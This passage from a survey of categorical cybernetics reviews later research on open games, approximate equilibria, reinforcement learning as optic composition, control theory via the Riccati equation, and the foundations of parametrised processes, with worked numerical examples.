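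The theorem shows that the framework covers a large, familiar class of games, but only for Nash equilibrium. In games played over time, some Nash equilibria depend on threats that a player would not want to carry out. The usual remedy is subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the strategies to be in equilibrium from every point in the game tree onwards. The companion paper leaves this and several other solution concepts for later.

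Arenas can be joined, regrouped and offered as alternatives, but games compose less freely because most of these operations do not carry over to selection relations in any standard way. The prisoner's dilemma shows why, because two maximisers are not the same as one maximiser of the pair. The recipe is therefore to build the whole arena first and add the players' goals last. The paper leaves open why a goal such as argmax nevertheless makes sense on every set of strategies.

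### Putting the reasoning inside the game

Capucci's *Diegetic Representation of Feedback in Open Games* (2023) raised a more basic objection. ("Diegetic" is a term from film and fiction for what exists inside the story's world.) *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* had described agents as systems attached to the top of an arena. Gradient descent fits that description because it is a lens attached to the parameter port, but a selection relation is only a label on the parameter object. By this standard, "open games with agency" have no agents. The comparison of alternatives also happens outside the game, after someone has closed the arena and handed the result to the selection relation.

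In Capucci's solution, the backward pass carries an entire payoff function instead of a single payoff. At the parameter port, a map called the Nashator splits the joint payoff function into one function for each player, holding the other players' strategies fixed. Each player is now a lens whose backward half takes the player's current strategy and payoff function and returns the set of strategies the player would be willing to switch to.

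In the prisoner's dilemma with the original payoffs, suppose the current strategies are (C, C). Ann receives a function with the values 3 for C and 5 for D, and returns D. Ben does the same, so the system sends (C, C) to the set {(D, D)}. Starting from (D, D), each player receives 0 for C and 1 for D, and the system again returns {(D, D)}. Only (D, D) belongs to the set that the system returns for it. Capucci proved that for any ordinary simultaneous game, the Nash equilibria are exactly the profiles with this property.

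This brings games much closer to neural networks. Payoff functions correspond to gradients, and a player's selection lens acts like gradient descent, turning feedback into a change of strategy. However, splitting a payoff function between players loses information, while splitting the gradient on a pair of weights does not, because the two separate gradients contain the same information as the original. At (D, D), for example, the functions that Ann and Ben receive don't include the payoff of 3 that each would get if both cooperated. Capucci attributes what is distinctive about non-cooperative games to this loss.

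The new version uses one fixed type of payoff for every game, so games with different numbers of players do not fit together naturally and every player can see everyone's payoffs. Capucci concedes that this defeats the purpose of compositionality and mentions a better version without developing it. A proof that the equilibria of a composite game follow from those of its parts was also left to later work.

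### Gluing and approximating

Hedges returned to the category of selection relations in 2024, in CyberCat Institute's *Colimits of Selection Functions*. Colimits are a general way of gluing objects together, and limits are the dual construction. For sets, a disjoint union is a colimit and a set of pairs is a limit. Hedges wanted to use them to reproduce, for games, a recent method of designing neural networks for complex data structures. Ordinary lenses lack many limits and colimits, so he used dependent lenses, in which the type of feedback can vary with the value sent forwards.

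The resulting category has all colimits but not all limits. Suppose two choices, a and b, lead to the same move, and one selection relation accepts only a while another accepts only b. Pushing each relation forward gives a relation that accepts the move. But no choice satisfies both original relations, so combining them first and then pushing forward gives a relation that accepts nothing. This doesn't happen when different choices always lead to different moves. Hedges had no serious examples of selection relations that need the dependent types, so the gain so far is mainly mathematical.

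A more practical extension covers players who are only roughly optimal. Ghani (2025), in *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory*, counts a choice as acceptable within a tolerance t if changing each payoff by at most t could make it exactly acceptable. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the other player cooperates, Ann gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. Cooperation is acceptable within a tolerance of 1, because raising the 3 to 4 and lowering the 5 to 4 makes the two choices equally good, even though Ann actually gets 2 less by cooperating. Ghani proves that for argmax, an acceptable choice never falls short of the best by more than twice the tolerance.

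The same adjustment works for Ben, so (C, C) is an approximate equilibrium. In general, approximating two players separately and taking their Nash product gives the same result as approximating the whole game, provided one can always tell whether two actions are the same, as one can for any finite set of actions. For games played in sequence, Ghani proves only that an approximate equilibrium of the whole is made up of approximate equilibria of the parts, and thinks the converse is unlikely to hold.

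The theory requires lenses not to magnify differences between payoffs as they pass them back. The lens that adds Ann's two payoffs breaks this rule under Ghani's measure of distance, because a difference of 1 in each payoff can become a difference of 2 in the total. Averaging the payoffs would satisfy the rule and lead to the same choices.

Ghani also had to reverse a definition from 2021. Capucci and colleagues had defined a map between selection relations as a lens that sends accepted choices to accepted choices. Approximation does not respect such maps, so Ghani instead requires that a choice be accepted whenever its image is. A similar condition appears in *Category of strategic games and presheaf corresponding to solution concepts* (2026), which studies whole games without dividing them into open pieces. There, Nash equilibria transfer consistently only along maps that reflect the order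 of preference, meaning that if one profile's image ranks at least as high as another's, the first profile must also rank at least as high as the second.

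## What have later researchers built on it, and what does it leave out?

Reinforcement learning was only sketched on the 2021 conference slides, but it has since become the fullest test of whether the framework is as general as claimed. A reinforcement learner, such as a program that teaches itself a board game, uses the rewards it collects to improve its behaviour. Its actions affect both those rewards and the situations it faces next.

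### Looking one step ahead

The standard model is a Markov decision process. It has a set X of states, a set A of actions, a function f that gives the next state (or the probability of each possible next state), and a function U that gives the reward for taking an action in a state. A policy π picks an action in each state. The value V(x) is the total reward the agent can expect from state x onwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor β between 0 and 1 for each step of delay.

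Nobody knows V at the start, so the usual method begins with a guess and improves it by looking one step ahead:

V′(x) = U(x, π(x)) + β·V(f(x, π(x))).

Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto (2022), in *Value Iteration is Optic Composition*, showed that this step attaches one more optic to the front of V. The optic's forward half moves the agent to the next state, and its backward half multiplies that state's estimated value by β and adds the reward just earned. V is a costate, like the outcome function a player faces in a game.

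One of their examples is a four-by-four grid with a reward of 1 in the top-left corner. Suppose β is 0.9, the policy always moves up, and the first guess is 1 for the corner and 0 elsewhere. The first composition gives the square below the corner a value of 0.9, the second gives the next square 0.81, and the third gives the bottom square 0.729. The other columns stay at 0, because moving up from them never reaches the corner. A second step, policy improvement, then switches each square to the action that looks best one step ahead, so the agent just to the right of the corner moves left. Value iteration alternates the two steps. After six rounds, every square has its correct value, down to about 0.53 in the opposite corner.

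These figures are correct only if the run ends at the rewarded corner, a condition missing from the paper's formulas. Otherwise the agent could stay there and collect a reward of 1 at every step, and the corner's value would approach 10.

Another example is a pendulum balanced on a moving cart, a textbook control theory problem of a kind missing from the 2021 paper. The state is the cart's position and speed and the pendulum's angle and angular speed, and the action is a push on the cart. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto divide time into steps and replace the equations of motion with linear ones that are accurate near the upright position. They acknowledge that continuous time is a serious challenge, because composing two morphisms means finishing one step before starting the next.

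Unlike the neural network example, random processes give a reason to use optics instead of lenses. A lens has to recompute its residual from its input. If the forward pass tosses a coin, sends the result onwards and stores a copy, a lens has to toss again to recompute the copy and might get a different result. An optic keeps the original result. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto also use the freedom to draw an optic's two halves from different categories. For random decision processes, they take the forward half from a category of random processes and the backward half from one suited to averages.

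### Learning from samples

The one-step formula requires f and U, but a reinforcement learner usually knows neither and has to learn from experience. In 2022 Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto conceded that their account of Q-learning, a standard method of this kind, made no essential use of optics. *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* brings such methods into the framework by adding parameters.

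Its simplest case is SARSA, named after the sample it learns from: a state s, an action a, a reward r, the next state s′ and the next action a′. The learner keeps a table Q of estimated values, one for each state-action pair. The sample is the parameter of a lens. The forward half picks out the pair (s′, a′), and the backward half turns the table's value v for that pair into a target of r + βv for the pair (s, a). With r = 2, v = 10 and β = 0.9, the target is 11. If the current entry for (s, a) is 8 and the learner moves it a tenth of the way towards the target, the new entry is 8.3.

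This calculation becomes part of the backward half of another lens, the model. The backward half corrects the table, and the forward half turns the table into a policy. The policy is the parameter of an agent, a parametrised optic that observes a state, acts, and sends back a record of what happened.

Several families of algorithms fit this pattern but differ in the feedback they use. Monte Carlo methods use the rewards from a whole run. Dynamic programming needs nothing from the agent, because f and U are already known. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network and the correction with a gradient. The diagrams also distinguish SARSA, whose target uses the action the agent takes next, from Q-learning, whose target uses the best next action in the table, whether or not the agent takes it.

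Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto regard this breadth as strong evidence that the approach is natural. It is good evidence that the diagrams can organise known algorithms, but it supports the 2021 definition less directly, because the SARSA lens takes the sample as its parameter and sends no feedback to it. Only the agent uses the parameter port in both directions. Their paper also defines its update operators by example instead of in general, and it leaves to future work the details of a guarantee that repeated updates converge.

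### Why policy improvement is not an optic

Textbooks treat value improvement and policy improvement as operators of the same type, called Bellman operators. The 2022 paper expressed value improvement as an optic but left the status of policy improvement unclear. *Categorical Models in Control Theory & Reinforcement Learning*, Rodríguez Sakamoto's 2025 doctoral thesis at Strathclyde, proves that policy improvement does not come from composing V with any optic.

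For sets and functions, composing V with an optic gives

x ↦ f\*(x, V(f(x))).

For each state x, the result depends on V at the single point f(x). Policy improvement has to compare V at every state that the agent could reach from x. If two actions with equal rewards lead to states L and R, the agent should go to L when V is 1 at L and 0 at R, but to R when V is 1 at L and 2 at R. An optic that evaluates V only at L cannot distinguish these cases, and one that evaluates V only at R fails on a similar pair. Rodríguez Sakamoto proves this with string diagrams, where policy improvement needs two steps that form a function, one ranging over states and one over actions, while value improvement needs only the one over states.

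Modelling games required selection relations because of the same obstacle. To choose well, a player has to know the consequences of every available choice, but an optic carries back the consequences of only the one made.

Policy improvement can still fit in the framework despite the theorem. In the model lens, a wire carries the whole table Q as data, and the forward half can apply argmax to it like any other function. Capucci's later treatment of games does something similar by sending entire payoff functions backwards. This requires the wire to carry every entry of the table, which is feasible for sixteen squares but not for chess, and is one reason practitioners replace tables with neural networks.

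Comparing every action is also impossible when the actions form a continuum, such as all the possible pushes on a cart. Control theorists often choose problems in which the best action has a formula. Suppose that a push u moves a cart from position x to x + u, and that each step costs x² + u². If the cost still to come is p·x² for some number p, calculus gives the best push as −p/(1 + p) times the current position. The cost from one step earlier is then again a multiple of x², with the new multiplier

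1 + p/(1 + p).

Starting from p = 0, the multiplier goes through 1, 1.5, 1.6 and about 1.615, and settles near 1.618. We now need only one number instead of a table of values, and a formula instead of a search over actions. The formula is the simplest case of the Riccati equation, which solves a large class of problems with linear motion and quadratic costs.

Rodríguez Sakamoto proves that this method respects composition, meaning that solving two stretches of a problem and joining the solutions gives the same result as joining the stretches and then solving, even if the laws of motion change from step to step. The thesis also turns the classical duality between this control problem and the Kalman filter into a functor. The Kalman filter estimates a system's hidden state from noisy measurements.

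These results finally bring mainstream control theory into the subject. But they rely on more specialised structure than a parametrised optic, including the linearity of the motion and an ordering of the cost functions. Rodríguez Sakamoto admits that the approach may seem inelegant to a category theorist, but argues that an account without such details may be useless to engineers.

### Repairing parallel composition

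Capucci and colleagues wanted to run parametrised processes side by side as well as in sequence. The order of the parameters then depends on how the combined process is described. Suppose a factory has two production lines, A and B, each with two machines, and every machine has a dial that represents a parameter. Describing the factory stage by stage lists the dials as A1, B1, A2, B2, while describing it line by line lists them as A1, A2, B1, B2.

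Capucci and colleagues removed the difference by assuming that parameters commute exactly, so that M ⊗ N and N ⊗ M are equal. They conceded that such categories are "rare in practice", and the assumption, taken literally, excludes both of their own applications. With strategies, the pair (cooperate, £5) differs from (£5, cooperate). With weights, doubling the first and tripling the second differs from tripling the first and doubling the second. The calculations for training and games still hold because they never rely on the two orders being identical, but the general theory needed a better foundation.

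Capucci and Gavranović (2022), in *Actegories for the Working Amthematician*, set out to provide one. Their monoidal actegories replace the equality with reversible maps, one of which rearranges parameters and data:

(M ⊗ N) • (X ⊗ Y) ≅ (M • X) ⊗ (N • Y).

The 2021 paper already included such a map but did not explain where it came from or which conditions it must satisfy. Capucci and Gavranović supplied the conditions and used them to show when optics can run in parallel. The 2021 paper also suggested that parallel composition in Para should work in general if Para is treated as a bicategory. Three years later, *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* still stated this as a belief, without proof.

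Capucci and Myers (2024) proved a version of it later that year in *Contextful Arrows via Wreath Products*. They treat Para as a double category, which has two kinds of arrows. In Para, these are parametrised processes and ordinary maps, which can relate one process to another. They proved that the double category has a symmetric parallel composition if parameters act on data in a suitably symmetric way.

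The second kind of arrow lets us compare systems with different inputs and outputs. For example, suppose one converter turns pounds into euros and another turns pence into cents at the same rate. Multiplying pounds by 100 to get pence and then using the second converter gives the same answer as using the first converter and then multiplying the euros by 100. In the 2021 version, a reparametrisation could change only the rate, so it could not express this relationship. Keeping systems and the maps between them in one structure also allowed Capucci and Myers to obtain Para from a general construction called a wreath product, and to derive parallel composition from that construction instead of checking it by hand.

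Their version of Para also lets the available parameters depend on the input. In chess, for example, the legal moves depend on the position. If a first process takes a position a and a move p, and a second takes the resulting position f(a, p) and a move q, the choice of p determines which moves q are available. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto left this dependence out of both their papers. Extending it to optics is harder. *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* describes optics with dependent types as only partially understood, although several groups had arrived at a common definition by May 2022.

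Researchers have also continued to discuss the residual. In an April 2022 seminar, Gavranović argued that treating optics and lenses as equivalent erases information about how a process runs, and that this information is crucial for understanding real systems. For example, a program that stores an intermediate result and one that recomputes it may give identical answers but use very different amounts of time and memory, yet they are the same optic under the sliding rule.

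### Is a parameter part of the input?

In Para, a controlled process is a map M • X → Y, so the parameter enters alongside the input. In a March 2022 talk, *Categories by Proxy and the Limits of Para*, Smithe argued that this "internal" view is too narrow to retain all the structure of the category in question. Smithe said an "external" view, in which a parameter selects a process from outside, is necessary for both philosophical and mathematical reasons (abstract in Hedges, 2022, *Intercats*, an archive of announcements for an online seminar).

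Randomness was one of Smithe's motivations. In favourable cases, a noisy process amounts to a random choice among deterministic ones. With a faulty thermometer, for example, an error is chosen at random and then added to the true temperature. The random choice naturally sits outside the deterministic process. Smithe had earlier tried to capture this external view with a map from parameters to a collection of processes, but describes that version as insufficient too in the abstract, and proposes a more elaborate one.

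Engineering design gives a more concrete example of external parameters. Furter, Huang and Zardini (2025), in *Composable Uncertainty in Symmetric Monoidal Categories for Design Problems*, start from a category whose morphisms record which resources are enough to provide which functions. One morphism might record how much power a motor needs to lift a given load, and another how heavy a battery must be to supply that power. A soft robot's designer must also choose a material, whose stiffness is uncertain. Furter and colleagues represent this choice as a map from materials to design problems, or to probability distributions over them, because stiffness is neither a function the robot provides nor a resource it consumes.

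Suppose that, for a chosen material, the motor can lift its load on 500 watts with probability 0.8, and a 2-kilogram battery can supply 500 watts with probability 0.9. If 500 watts is the only power level considered and the two uncertainties are independent, the combined design works with probability 0.72. Furter and colleagues prove that adding parameters in this way preserves the category's existing structure, including its feedback loops, which parametrised optics lack. But the order of the parameters causes the same problem as in the factory, and they also solve it by recording a rearrangement.

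Defenders of the internal view can reply that the two views often agree. For example, a function of an exchange rate and a sum in pounds contains the same information as a rule that assigns a conversion function to each rate. In general, the views agree when the action of parameters on data is closed, meaning that the possible processes from X to Y form an object of the category of parameters. Sets and functions satisfy this condition, so for ordinary games the choice between the views is a matter of taste.

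The reply fails for neural networks because the smooth functions from one list of numbers to another cannot be described by a finite list of numbers, so Smooth is not closed. One can still let a bare set of weights select a smooth function from outside, but then nothing requires the function to vary smoothly with the weights, as gradient descent needs. The internal view requires this smoothness. The external view suits parameters that need no feedback, and *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* uses it for the SARSA lens. Smithe was therefore right that Para does not cover every kind of parameter, but it handles well the cases that most need a two-way parameter port.

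### Which parts other work has used

Much of the later work uses only part of the 2021 construction. The 2022 paper on value iteration uses optics without a parameter port and leaves proper use of the full framework for later. Capucci and Myers generalise Para and mention parametrised lenses only as one motivating example. Furter and colleagues use parameters without optics. The agents in *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* come closest to the original idea, with policies going in through the parameter port and experience coming back out.

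That paper also lists deep learning, Bayesian inference, game theory and software servers as parts of categorical cybernetics. Parts of this research area are older than the 2021 paper, so the list is a poor measure of the 2021 paper's influence.

The same distinction applies to software. In 2019 Hedges and Wolfram Barfuss programmed value iteration for a model in which countries choose between cutting emissions and risking a climate collapse, and checked the results against Barfuss's existing code. Philipp Zahn later wrote a much more advanced reinforcement-learning program, which was closed-source as of 2022. Both programs used the older open games. In June 2022 Keno Fischer of Julia Computing gave a seminar on using optics to compute derivatives in the programming language Julia, an application that needs the two-way flow but not necessarily a controller. Rodríguez Sakamoto proposes, as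 future work, a software library that would let engineers assemble controllers for large systems from parts they had already solved or verified.

Capucci and colleagues did not discuss AI safety in their 2021 paper; the connection came later, partly through funding. In a later paper, Capucci and Myers acknowledge grants from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and Capucci has a project in its Safeguarded AI programme. That paper develops general mathematics for processes that depend on context, and none of its stated results are about the safety of any AI system.
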